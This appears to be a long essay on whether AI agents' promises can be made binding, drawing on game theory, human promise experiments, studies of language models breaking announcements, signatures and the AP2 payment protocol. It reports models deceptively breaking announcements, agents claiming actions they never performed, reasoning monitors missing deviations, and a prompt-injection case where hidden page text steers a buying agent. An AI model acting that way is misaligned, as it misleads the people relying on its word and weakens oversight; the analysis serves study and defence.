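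Suppose two agents want the same hour on a shared computer. They seal their bids and then open them, and the computer's scheduler gives the hour to the higher bidder and blocks the other's job. The allocation passes the test because the losing agent cannot start its job, whatever it does next. Both agents do have to trust whoever runs the scheduler. Suppose instead that an agent processing customer records for a client seals the sentence "I will delete the records when the job is done". This protocol fails the test because the agent can open the message correctly and still keep the records.

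## Promises kept without enforcement

The agent that promised to delete a client's records may do so even though nothing forces it to. People keep many promises that no one could enforce, and language models keep some. Once the listener believes a promise, keeping it may be the sender's best choice, or the sender may care about keeping its word. Farrell and Rabin accordingly reject both the idea that talk generally leads people to efficient outcomes and the idea that no one should ever believe it.

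### Announcements worth carrying out

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and gives each 10. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 10q to A, so A hunts stag if q is above 0.3. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

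Suppose A now says "I will hunt stag." If B believes this, B does best by hunting stag too. A then gets 10 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare, so A wants to do what it announced. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing, because its sender would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. "I will deliver" is not self-committing in the exchange game, because if B believed it and delivered, A would get 2 for delivering and 3 for withholding.

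The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In his version of the game, two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If the hunters choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. "I will hunt stag" is still self-committing, since 9 is more than 8. But suppose A doubts B and privately plans to hunt hare. A gets 8 if B hunts stag and 7 if B hunts hare, so A still wants B to expect stag. A will therefore announce "stag" whatever it plans, and B learns nothing from the announcement. If B thinks A will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 9q to B and hunting hare is worth 8q + 7(1 − q), so B does better with stag only if q is above 7/8.

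The table compares the sender's payoffs in the three games after the sender announces that it will hunt stag or deliver. The listener hunts stag or delivers in return if it believes the announcement, and hunts hare or withholds if it doesn't.

| Game | Sender keeps its word, listener believes it | Sender breaks its word, listener believes it | Sender breaks its word, listener does not believe it |
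|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt with hare worth 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Exchange game | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the game with hare worth 3, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so it gains nothing by lying. It would gain 1 by lying in Aumann's game and 2 in the exchange game. Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help his hunters a good deal. Gary Charness later tested this with human players. Announcements often led to the efficient outcome when players sent them before choosing an action, but worked less well when players had already chosen.

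A fine can turn the exchange game into either kind of stag hunt, depending on its size. Suppose an agent pays f for withholding from a partner who delivered. If B delivers, A gets 2 for delivering and 3 − f for withholding, so "I will deliver" is self-committing when f is above 1. If A plans to withhold, it gets 3 − f if B delivers and 1 if B withholds, so it gains by misleading B when f is below 2. With a fine of 1.5, each agent would keep its promise if it expected the other to deliver, but an agent planning to withhold would make the same promise. With a fine above 2, an agent planning to withhold would rather its partner knew the plan.

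Sealing the announcement doesn't help in any of these games. Where hare is worth 3, A's unsealed announcement is enough, and sealing it only hides what B needs to know before choosing. If A opens the seal before they hunt, B learns what it would have learned from plain text. In Aumann's game, a hare hunter and a stag hunter can both seal "I will hunt stag" and open it correctly, so a valid opening does not tell B which one it faces. B could learn from a signature who made the announcement, but not what that hunter plans to do. In the exchange game, A still gains by withholding, whatever form its promise takes.

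### People who keep their word

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. In each round, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more into it. Each person had a reason to overuse the resource. When each person had 25 tokens a round, groups that could not talk earned about 21% of the most the resource could yield, groups that held one discussion earned 55%, and groups that talked repeatedly earned 73%. Nobody could enforce what the groups agreed.

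In other groups, members could pay to fine each other but could not talk. These groups earned 37%, or only 9% after subtracting the cost of fining. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 93%, or 90% after costs. So talking alone worked much better than fining alone. But the same eight people met round after round, so anyone who broke an agreement had to face the others again, unlike two agents that trade only once.

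In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied a game that each pair of players played only once. Player A could stay out, in which case both players got $5, or go in and let player B decide. B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. An A who got nothing could not tell whether B had kept the $14 or the roll had failed. When B could send A a written message first, the share of As who went in rose from 56% to 74%, and the share of Bs who chose to roll rose from 44% to 67%.

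Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt. B dislikes letting A down, and a promise raises what B thinks A expects. Suppose B thinks A expects a roll with probability t. A then expects 10t dollars on average, and B disappoints A by that amount if B keeps everything. If each dollar of disappointment costs B g in guilt, B compares

- rolling: 10
- keeping everything: 14 − 10gt

B rolls if gt is above 0.4. With g = 0.5, B keeps the money when t is 0.6 but rolls when t is 0.9. Sending a promise can raise t from 0.6 to 0.9, which changes B's choice without changing the dollar payoffs.

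Christoph Vanberg suspected that people keep promises partly for their own sake, and not only to avoid guilt about disappointing someone. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) reports his experiment to separate the two motives. Pairs of people exchanged messages before chance gave one of them the decision to roll or keep. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner, but the new partner was unaware of the switch. The new partner therefore expected as much as the old one would have, so guilt should have had the same effect. Deciders who still faced the person they had made a promise to rolled about three-quarters of the time, while those who faced a new partner who had received someone else's promise rolled a little more than half of the time. Giving one's word seems to matter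 beyond the expectations it creates.

A much larger experiment suggests that both findings have limits. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, recruited 3,003 people in the United States to play a five-player centipede game. Players moved in order, and the player in position i could either take 10 × i points and end the game, leaving the others 5 each, or pass. If all five passed, each got 30. The fifth player would get more by taking 50 than by passing, so a fourth player who foresaw this would take 40, and the same reasoning runs back to the first player, who would take 10.

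Players in three of the four groups could send a promise to the player just before them in the chain. One group had to promise either to pass or to take, one could also stay silent, and one had to pay 5 points to send any promise. Without promises, 61% of players passed, compared with 69% when promises were compulsory, 64% when they were optional and 60% when they cost 5 points. Only the increase to 69% was statistically significant. The chance that all five players passed was 7.2% without promises and 14.6% with compulsory ones.

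People kept 77.6% of compulsory promises to pass, 80.9% of optional ones and 82.1% of paid ones, whereas language models broke 56.6% of their announcements in the one-shot games described earlier. But most of the people who kept a promise would probably have passed anyway, since 61% did so without one. The 8-point increase in passing is a better measure of the effect of compulsory promises.

Paying to send a promise doesn't bind the sender. A player who had paid the 5-point fee lost those points whether it then passed or took, so the payment did not change which choice was better. Casal and colleagues found no significant difference in how often players kept paid and free promises, though paid promises could have been more reliable if only sincere players had bought them. An agent that hashes or signs a message has likewise already done the computation before it chooses whether to deliver.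 For a payment to work as a stake, the sender must lose the money only if it breaks the promise.

People therefore have motives that the payoffs in the exchange game leave out, but sealing a promise can weaken them. If A seals its promise, B does not know what A promised, so A has no raised expectations to disappoint. A still knows that it gave its word, so the motive Vanberg found might survive. However, Casal and colleagues cite work by Schwartz, Spires and Young (2019) in which private commitments did not reliably increase cooperation, and until A opens it, a sealed promise is closer to a private commitment than to a promise B has heard.

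### How language models treat announcements

An average rate of broken promises is a poor measure of whether a model is trustworthy. In one-shot games, Shi and colleagues assigned models every possible announcement in turn and told them to maximise their own payout. In one game, the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, and each person gains by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. A model that ignores its announcement and always orders the expensive dish breaks the half of its announcements that said "cheap". In another game, players choose how many of 5 tokens to give to a common pool, and a model that always gives nothing breaks five announcements out of six, or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both had these rates, 50% and 83%, at every group size.

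Those two models behaved as if there were no announcement, as a payoff-maximising agent should according to the theory in the exchange game. Shi and colleagues also had another model read the explanations that models gave for 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no recognition that the model was breaking its announcement. This fits a model that only computes the best action. At the other end of the range, the small model Qwen3-30B broke 29.4% of its announcements on average and none in the common-pool game, where it gave whatever number of tokens the researchers had announced for it.

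In their later study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. Five copies of a model played ten rounds of each of six games. In each round they wrote a private plan, made public announcements in turn, and then privately chose their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other. The table gives the share of announcements broken in three of the games, with the average payoff per round in brackets.

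| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | Payoff if nobody cooperates | Payoff if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (2.00) | 26.7% (2.00) | 98.4% (2.99) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Common pool | 25.5% (5.15) | 19.8% (5.59) | 87.6% (5.38) | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Weakest link | 15.3% (0.62) | 0.0% (5.00) | 25.0% (2.44) | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, depending on which of the six games it played, and GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7%. Claude's rate was highest in the volunteer's dilemma, in which one player must give up a small gain to spare the whole group a large loss. Because the rates vary so much between games, a trading partner could not rely on a single figure for either model.

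The rates of broken announcements don't measure harm either. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 mostly announced "cheap" and ordered the expensive dish. The Llama agents announced "expensive" but ordered the cheap dish, so they broke almost every announcement by cooperating, and earned nearly the maximum. Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, because it had begun to announce truthfully that it would order the expensive dish. Its payoff stayed at about 2.00 in every round, so it had not begun to cooperate. A reputation system that scored agents on keeping their word would have rewarded Claude for this change, although the other diners were no better off.

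In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If everyone else chooses 5, a player gets 15 − 10 = 5 for choosing 5 and 12 − 8 = 4 for choosing 4. An announcement of 5 is therefore self-committing, as it would be in a stag hunt. A player who plans a low effort gains nothing if the others work harder, so it has no reason to mislead them. Claude announced 5 and chose 5 in all 1,000 cases. GPT-5.2 and Llama did much worse. A self-committing announcement gives an agent a reason to keep its word, but the other agents must also believe it.

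When Shi and colleagues mixed models in the diner's dilemma, believing announcements lowered an agent's payoff. A Llama agent that announced first in a group with four Claude agents tended to order the cheap dish after they announced "cheap", but the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent earned 0.02 per round and the Claude agents earned 2.62. When the Llama agent announced last, after seeing every other announcement, its payoff was −0.10. It had more information, but it treated the announcements as binding.

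### What one word can do

Language models do much better when the payoffs favour coordination. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt. Each model got 10 if all four hunted stag, but a lone stag hunter got 0. A hare hunter got 3 whatever the others did. Without communication, the models never hunted stag. When each could send the group a single non-binding word before choosing, they chose stag 96.7% of the time. The models soon settled on the word "stag", which worked better than words such as "together".

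Aumann's objection does not apply to these payoffs, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others believe. The risk is still larger than in the two-player game. If each of the other three hunts stag independently with probability p, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if 10p³ is above 3, which requires p above about 0.67. One word from each player was enough to produce that much confidence.

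Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a game closer to the exchange game. Four players could put tokens into a pool, the experimenters multiplied the pool and divided it equally, and the players could then pay to punish each other. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player who put in one token got back 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 tokens from it. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because agents who announced that they would cooperate attracted exploitation and punishment.

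With a multiplier of 4, a player who put in one token got the whole token back, so contributing did not lower that player's payoff. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100% and the average payoff from 457.9 to 480. Madmoun and Lahlou report that stronger models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, went from no cooperation to full cooperation when they could talk. That check also used the multiplier of 4, so it does not show whether those models would keep a promise that lowered their own payoff.

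*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) puts a liar into the same stag hunt. One of the four agents always announced "stag" and always hunted hare, so the group could never catch a stag. The other agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% of the time in the second. Models that gave up on the stag for good after one betrayal earned 2.42 per round, while those that kept trying to cooperate earned 0.45. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up in all 17 of its games in one set of four-player groups, while Qwen2.5-72B usually kept trying. The liar gained nothing by lying, since it got 3 per round in any case. In Aumann's version of the game, a real agent would have had a reason to behave this way.

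In a further test by El Mir and colleagues, each agent saw messages only from its two neighbours. When the prompt explained this restriction, all four agents hunted stag together in only 5% of rounds. When the prompt mentioned neither the restriction nor the number of players, they did so in every round. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that an agent that knows about hidden messages starts to worry about what the unseen players intend. An agent holding a sealed string also knows that something is hidden from it. A sealed promise might therefore reduce cooperation in a stag hunt that a plain promise would have made easy, though their experiment didn't use seals.

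Non-binding messages can also change behaviour where theory predicts they should have no effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* tested four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in ten-round games that included a prisoner's dilemma. One non-binding sentence before each action raised the share of cooperative choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the game. It also reduced how often the agents changed their action from one round to the next, from 63.8% of cases to 18.9%. The models had been switching back and forth in patterns that served no obvious strategy, so the sentence may have steadied them as much as it persuaded them. Larger models that compute their best reply more reliably might not respond the same way.

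Newer models have made progress on a more basic failure, promising something the agent has no means to do. For example, a chatbot without a scheduler cannot keep a promise to remind its user of something the next day, because it does nothing until the user sends another message. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent 293 follow-up requests to agents with different tools. When the agent had no tools and no information about its own limits, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters promised a later action they could not perform, or claimed to have done something they had not, in 45.9% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4.4%, mostly because it declined or told users how to get the result themselves. The same model also judged the replies, including its own.

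A signature on "I will remind you tomorrow" would be valid even though the user would get no reminder. Tang and colleagues also found an easy way to catch such promises. The agent can keep a promise only if it has the right tools, and the operator can check for them when the agent makes the promise. In some cases, the agent had a scheduler and said it would send a reminder, but didn't call the scheduler. Checking for that call gives the user better evidence that the reminder will come than checking who signed the message.

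No published experiment seems to have had models make the same promise in plain, signed and sealed form and compared how often they kept it. The test would be easy to add to Shi and colleagues' games. It would need to measure both whether the sender keeps the promise and whether the receiver relies on it, because signing might make the receiver trust a promise more without making the sender more likely to keep it.

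### A disposition that others can check

If some agents keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them, an agent that could prove it was one of them would have a strategic commitment. The economist Robert Frank made this argument about people in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a partner can be trusted with deals that a purely self-interested person would never get. Guilt makes people forgo the gains from cheating, but it can leave them better off overall if others can recognise it and it is hard to fake. If it were easy to fake, cheats would imitate the signs and honest people would lose their advantage. Frank pointed to signs of emotion such as blushing, which are difficult to produce at will.

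If breaking its promise to a partner who delivered would bother an agent in the exchange game as much as losing 2 units, the agent has the same incentives as one facing a fine of 2. This disposition therefore passes the test for binding an action, because it changes what the agent expects to get from withholding. But B cannot tell from the sentence, signature or hash whether an agent has the disposition, because an agent without it could send identical ones.

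Suppose the agents take turns, A moves first, and B has promised to deliver in return. A gets 2 if it delivers and B keeps the promise, 0 if it delivers and B breaks it, and 1 if it withholds. A should deliver if the chance that B keeps its promise is above one half. Now suppose A has a test that 90% of promise-keepers pass, but so do 20% of promise-breakers. If half of all agents are promise-keepers, an agent that passes is one with probability

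(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

and A should trade. If only one agent in ten is a promise-keeper, the probability is one third and A should withhold. If promise-breakers learn to pass as often as promise-keepers, the test no longer tells A anything.

Testing a model is in some ways easier than testing a person. Researchers can copy the model and run the copies thousands of times in private, as Shi and colleagues did for about 126,000 agent-rounds, and its weights need not change between the test and the trade. But a few games are not enough, because in their tests Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke most of them in another. A would need tests with the payoffs of its own trade, including the highest gain B could make by cheating, and would have to consider that B might behave differently when it recognises a test.

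Monitoring a model's reasoning might help. In the games in *When Agents Lie* with the most broken announcements, the model's private plan had already stated the deviation in more than 90% of cases, so a monitor could have spotted it before the other players acted. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, GPT-5.2's plan stated the deviation for only 4.5% of its broken announcements, and the models in the one-shot study mostly broke announcements without mentioning it. A monitor looking for an intention to deceive would miss an agent that recalculates and chooses the action with the higher payoff.

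An agent that keeps its promises must also know when a promise has ended. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace chat where several people could speak to them. Smaller models kept their promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. A third party who wants B to withhold what it promised A might therefore only need to tell B to do so.

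An agent built on a reliable model can still be unreliable, because its operator can change the prompt. Madmoun and Lahlou added short lessons from earlier games, many about how cooperation collapses, to the start of their models' prompts. Groups with those lessons earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for groups without them. B's principal could have a similar effect on B by adding one sentence to its prompt after A finished testing. A would therefore need proof of which model and prompt B is running, and assurance that nobody can change either before B delivers. A would also need to know that B has the means to deliver and that B's principal cannot stop it.

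## Evidence from signatures and hashes

Suppose A signs "I will deliver", B delivers first, and A then delivers nothing. A has gained, and B has a validly signed promise. The signature did not make A deliver, but it may still help B later if someone is willing to act on it.

### From promise to consequence

For A to be penalized for the breach, B needs a promise that outsiders can trace to A and a record of what A did. Someone has to compare the two, and someone whose decision counts has to judge whether A broke the promise. Then someone has to respond, for instance by taking money from A or refusing to trade with it.

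A signature lets an outsider check which key made a statement. A timestamped hash, which a trusted service has signed together with the current time, shows that a text already existed at that time, because nobody could feasibly find a different text with the same hash later. A tamper-evident log is a list in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Correcting the next entry changes its hash too, and so on to the end of the log, so anyone who noted the log's latest hash can detect the change.

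| Link in the chain | Signature | Timestamped hash | Tamper-evident log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Which key made it | That it existed by a certain time | That nobody has removed or reworded it |
| Record of the action | Which key made the record | That the record existed by a certain time | That nobody has removed or reworded the record |
| Comparison | That both texts are genuine | A latest possible date for each text | The order in which the entries went in |
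| Judgement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Response | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Signatures and hashes protect a record once someone has made it, but they cannot ensure that the record is true or that anyone makes one. An agent can sign "I have delivered" without delivering, and the signature will be valid. A signed promise is not a record of the action either, because the agent signs it before acting. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) lists partial logging, where an agent proves only its favourable actions, among the weaknesses of cryptographic evidence.

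An auditor can find missing records by comparing A's records with others that A does not control. The IETF's *Cedulon* (2026), an individual's draft rather than an agreed internet standard, proposes this for payments. The auditor compares signed receipts with an authenticated extract from the payment system to find payments that have no receipt. The draft also describes a signed statement, made before payment, that fixes the goods, the price and a hash of the acceptance criteria, so neither buyer nor seller can change those criteria in a later dispute.

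### When only the promise is provable

B takes A's signed promise to deliver a unit to a judge and reports that nothing arrived. A replies that it delivered and that B is lying to get a second unit for free. The judge has a signed promise and two contradictory stories, whichever agent is telling the truth, so a judge who follows a fixed rule must give the same verdict in both cases. A rule that blames A punishes an honest agent whenever B is lying, while a rule that blames nobody lets A withhold the unit without penalty.

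*Accountability* (2010), a paper on cryptographic protocols by Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt, defines this problem precisely. A judge is a procedure that examines the evidence from one run of a protocol and issues verdicts. The protocol provides accountability for a goal, such as "both units arrive", if the judge is fair and complete. A fair judge practically never blames a party that followed the protocol. A complete judge blames at least some of the culprits whenever the goal fails because someone misbehaved.

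A judge's verdict may name a culprit ("A misbehaved") or only narrow the suspects ("A or B misbehaved"). Küsters and colleagues use the term individual accountability when the judge can always name at least one culprit. In the delivery dispute, the judge can fairly say only that A or B misbehaved, and nobody is likely to fine A on that basis.

More signatures from A and B do not solve the problem. A could ask for a signed receipt, but B might take the unit and refuse to sign. If B signs first, A might keep the unit. A carrier that both trust could sign for each parcel at collection and at delivery. The judge could then tell who is lying, as long as the carrier is honest.

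Some breaches leave no trace that a carrier or anyone else could record. The agent that promised to delete its client's records could sign a report saying it had deleted them while keeping a copy on another machine. The client could prove that the agent made the promise and claimed to have kept it, but might never discover the copy.

Küsters and colleagues also applied their definition to published protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions. They found unexpected weaknesses, and one protocol was unusable in practice until they repaired it. So a protocol may not show who cheated, even if specialists designed it to expose cheating.

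### When the promise and the breach are both provable

Sometimes an agent breaks a promise by signing something. Suppose A sells time on a shared computer and signs the statement "B has the computer at 3 o'clock on Tuesday, and I will give that hour to nobody else." A then signs the same statement with C's name in place of B's. If B and C compare their statements, they will see that A cannot honour both. Anyone with A's public key can verify the signatures, and neither buyer could have forged them, so a judge does not need to rely on anyone's testimony.

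B and C have to compare their statements from A, however. If A shows each buyer only that buyer's statement, both may think everything is fine until Tuesday. A public log of all A's sales would help, as long as buyers refuse any sale not in it.

A public log can also make some failures to act provable. Suppose A promises to publish a report in the log by noon and includes the report's hash in the promise. If the log has no matching report at noon, anyone can check the promise and see that A broke it. A might claim that the log's operator refused the entry, so the judge must either trust the operator or allow A to use any of several logs. The method works only for actions that consist of publishing data, so it cannot show whether a parcel arrived or whether an agent deleted every copy of a file.

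### Catching a cheat and deterring one

B and C can now prove that A sold the same hour twice, but the proof alone takes nothing away from A, who still has both payments.

Cryptographers face a similar problem in secure computation, where several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Many designs assumed either that everyone followed the protocol while trying to learn what they could, or that a dishonest party might do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described a case between these extremes, a covert adversary who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Their protocols allow some chance of successful cheating, but guarantee that the honest parties detect an attempt with at least a fixed probability, ε, called the deterrence factor.

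A simplified version of one of their methods shows where ε comes from. One party prepares an encrypted program for the other to run. Because it might tamper with the program, it has to prepare ten copies. The other party picks nine at random, has the first party open them, checks them, and runs the tenth. A party that tampered with one copy escapes only if that copy is the one left over, so it is caught with probability ε = 9/10. Using two copies takes much less work, but lowers ε to 1/2.

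The same probability fits into the exchange game. Suppose that B delivers, that a judge will establish any breach by A with probability ε, and that A then loses F. A's expected payoffs are

- from delivering: 2
- from withholding: 3 − εF

A delivers only if εF is above 1. The fine of 2 that was enough when detection was certain leaves A indifferent when ε is 1/2. If F is zero, withholding is worth 3 even when ε is 1 and everyone is certain to learn what A did. If ε is zero, as in the delivery dispute without a carrier, withholding is worth 3 however large F is. Deterring A therefore requires both a penalty and a way to establish the breach.

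Aumann and Lindell had in mind businesses, governments and similar bodies that already face embarrassment and lost business if they are caught cheating, so they could leave the penalty out of the mathematics. An AI agent with a new key and no regular customers may have much less to lose.

In basic covert security protocols, an honest party that catches a cheat may be unable to convince anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) describes protocols that give the honest party a certificate of the cheating to show to outsiders. An agent that hopes a court or a marketplace will punish its partner needs this certificate as much as it needs to detect the cheating.

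### A purchase under AP2

AP2, the payment protocol whose signed records were discussed earlier, covers more of the chain than a signature alone does. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates the current version, 0.2, to April 2026. Google released it while donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for open standards, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. UCP, a shopping protocol, still built on version 0.2 in the 25 August 2026 release of its *AP2 Mandates Extension*.

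An example in AP2's documentation concerns a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, which a user wants an agent to buy unattended. The signatures come in this order:

1. The user approves a set of limits: this model of shoe, this shop, and no more than $200. The approval takes place on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved. It produces two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Either the user's own credential signs them, or the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf. The mandates contain the agent's public key and, in the example, expire after an hour.
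2. The shop signs a checkout listing one pair of shoes at $199.
3. The agent uses its own key to sign two closed mandates for this particular purchase. The checkout mandate goes to the shop, and the payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout.
4. The shop and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the user's limits, and then return signed receipts.

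If the user is present, the user approves the final purchase directly and the agent's signature is unnecessary.

The $200 limit does bind an action. If the agent tries to pay $250 under these mandates, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the companies checking the payment mandate to reject the payment. The limit holds because the parties controlling the payment treat the signed message as a condition for acting, as does the scheduler that blocks the losing bidder's job.

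According to AP2, the shop's signature on the checkout signals that it will fulfil the order, so it works as a signed promise to send the shoes, but nothing in the protocol makes the shop send them. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* describes a receipt, signed by the shop, that records whether the shop accepted the purchase, who issued the receipt and when, the hash of the mandate, and an order number. The payment receipt in AP2's *Payment Mandate* is similar, with a payment number and confirmation numbers from the companies involved. Neither receipt has a field for whether the shoes arrived.

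In a dispute, whoever checks the evidence verifies both mandates, recomputes the hash of the checkout, and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. The checkout mandate and its receipt may have to come from the agent or the shop, which could be on opposite sides of the dispute. But the payment mandate also contains the hash of the checkout, and the card network may have its own copy, so neither side can substitute a different checkout. AP2 requires a signing method that includes randomness, so that someone with only the hash cannot guess the contents of the checkout. The random string r serves the same purpose in a hash commitment.

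This evidence settles some disputes much better than others:

- If the user denies having authorised the purchase, the open mandates show the limits and the closed ones show a price within them.
- If the shop charges $219, the payment mandate for $199 exposes the difference.
- If the shoes never arrive, the documents prove that the shop made the promise and that the payment went through. The user still needs other evidence that the shop broke its promise, such as a carrier's tracking record.

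According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an adjudicator such as the card network would decide the dispute by comparing the user's mandate with the complaint. The specification leaves the procedure for resolving disputes out of scope and describes AP2's contribution as evidence that helps payment networks work out who is liable. Who finally pays for the missing shoes therefore depends on the card network's rules and perhaps on a court.

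The evidence also has to reach the people who decide. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that shops, card issuers and networks do not routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments.

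### A key is not an agent

AP2 checks the agent only through its key. The open mandate contains a public key, and the agent's signature is valid if whatever produced it could use the matching private key. The system using that key can change a great deal and its signatures will still be valid.

The operator might replace the model during the hour between the user's approval and the purchase. The mandates would still be valid, even though the user had chosen the agent because of how the old model behaved.

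Two copies of an agent that share a key might each use the same open mandate to buy a pair of shoes. AP2 therefore forbids an agent to present a mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt, and payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates. A restarted agent could also buy a second pair if it has lost its memory of the first purchase, so AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the receipts to be protected from tampering by the agent's own language model.

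An attacker can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text that the agent reads. Suppose the user allows two shops and a maximum of $200. One shop sells the shoes for $120. The other charges $199, and its product page contains hidden text telling AI agents to buy there. If the agent obeys, it signs a valid mandate for $199, and every check passes because the purchase is within the user's limits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, written before version 0.2, had already identified agent coercion and fake mandates as vulnerabilities.

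AP2's designers treat an agent built on a language model as a potential attacker. They suggest having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. AP2's *Agent Authorization* also requires the company that provides the agent to keep its own signing key out of the agent's reach. These precautions stop a steered agent from going beyond its limits, but they do not improve the choices it makes within them.

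The gap matters less if B only wants someone to answer for a broken promise. If A's principal has agreed to answer for whatever A's key signs, B does not need to know which model was running, although the case is harder if the principal says someone stole the key. To predict whether A will deliver, B needs to know about the model and its instructions, not the key.

### Signed claims and other grounds for trust

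Agents also sign descriptions of themselves. Under A2A, the protocol that lets agents find each other, an agent publishes an "AgentCard" listing its identity and skills. Hu and Rong point out that signing these claims does not verify that they are true. An agent may deliberately exaggerate its abilities, or a language model may be wrong about what it can do.

Hu and Rong compare six grounds on which one agent might trust another. The table applies them to a partner that has promised to deliver.

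| Ground for trust | What B relies on | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential, often from a third party | It may be out of date |
| Claim | The partner's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of an action or a state | It covers only what someone chose to prove |
| Stake | Money the partner can lose | Someone must first establish the breach |
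| Reputation | Other agents' past experience | The partner may behave well until a large trade |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the partner can do | Preventing harmful actions does not make the partner deliver |

A signature on a promise proves which key signed it, but the statement "I will deliver" is still a claim. Hu and Rong make a related point that proofs guarantee integrity rather than alignment, since an agent can correctly prove that it followed a harmful policy.

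Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground is sufficient and recommend stricter requirements as the possible harm grows. For small, reversible payments, they suggest signed authorisations, durable receipts and small refundable deposits. For high stakes, they want each transaction to carry a cryptographic proof, a hardware attestation or confirmation by several validators, with deposits or insurance matched to the worst possible loss. They compared designs but did not test whether agents keep more promises under such rules. Combining grounds is still sensible, because each ground in the table fails in a different way.

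Hu and Rong examined AP2 in 2025, before version 0.2, but their main criticisms still apply. Its mandates show that a user authorised a payment, but not that the agent reasoned correctly when choosing what to buy. AP2 also has no standard deposit for an agent to forfeit, so any penalty for misbehaviour has to come from outside the protocol.

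## Money at stake

AP2 does not include a deposit, but two agents can add one. Before the exchange game, A can give money to someone who returns it if A delivers and keeps it if A does not. This deposit passes the test for binding an action, but how well it binds depends on its size and on how reliably someone can tell whether A broke its promise.

### From deposit to forfeit

Suppose A promises to deliver by Tuesday and transfers its stake to a marketplace that both agents use. On Tuesday A delivers or withholds. B reports what arrived, A may reply, and a judge compares their accounts with A's signed promise. A then gets the stake back or forfeits it.

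The stake has to stay locked until the judge has ruled. If A could withdraw it on Wednesday, B would have one day to notice that nothing had arrived and prove it. A day may be enough for a parcel, but it is far too short for a promise to delete customer records, because the client might learn of the breach only when a copy leaks a year later.

The loss must also matter to whoever makes the choice. If A's principal puts up the money, and A's only instruction is to end the day with as many units as possible, A has no reason to care about the stake.

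### How large the stake must be

Let s be the stake. Let p be the probability that the judge establishes a breach when A has withheld, and e the probability that A wrongly loses its stake when it has delivered. Assume that A is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, so a 10% chance of losing 10 units is as bad as losing 1 unit for certain. If B delivers, A's expected payoffs are

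- from delivering: 2 − es
- from withholding: 3 − ps

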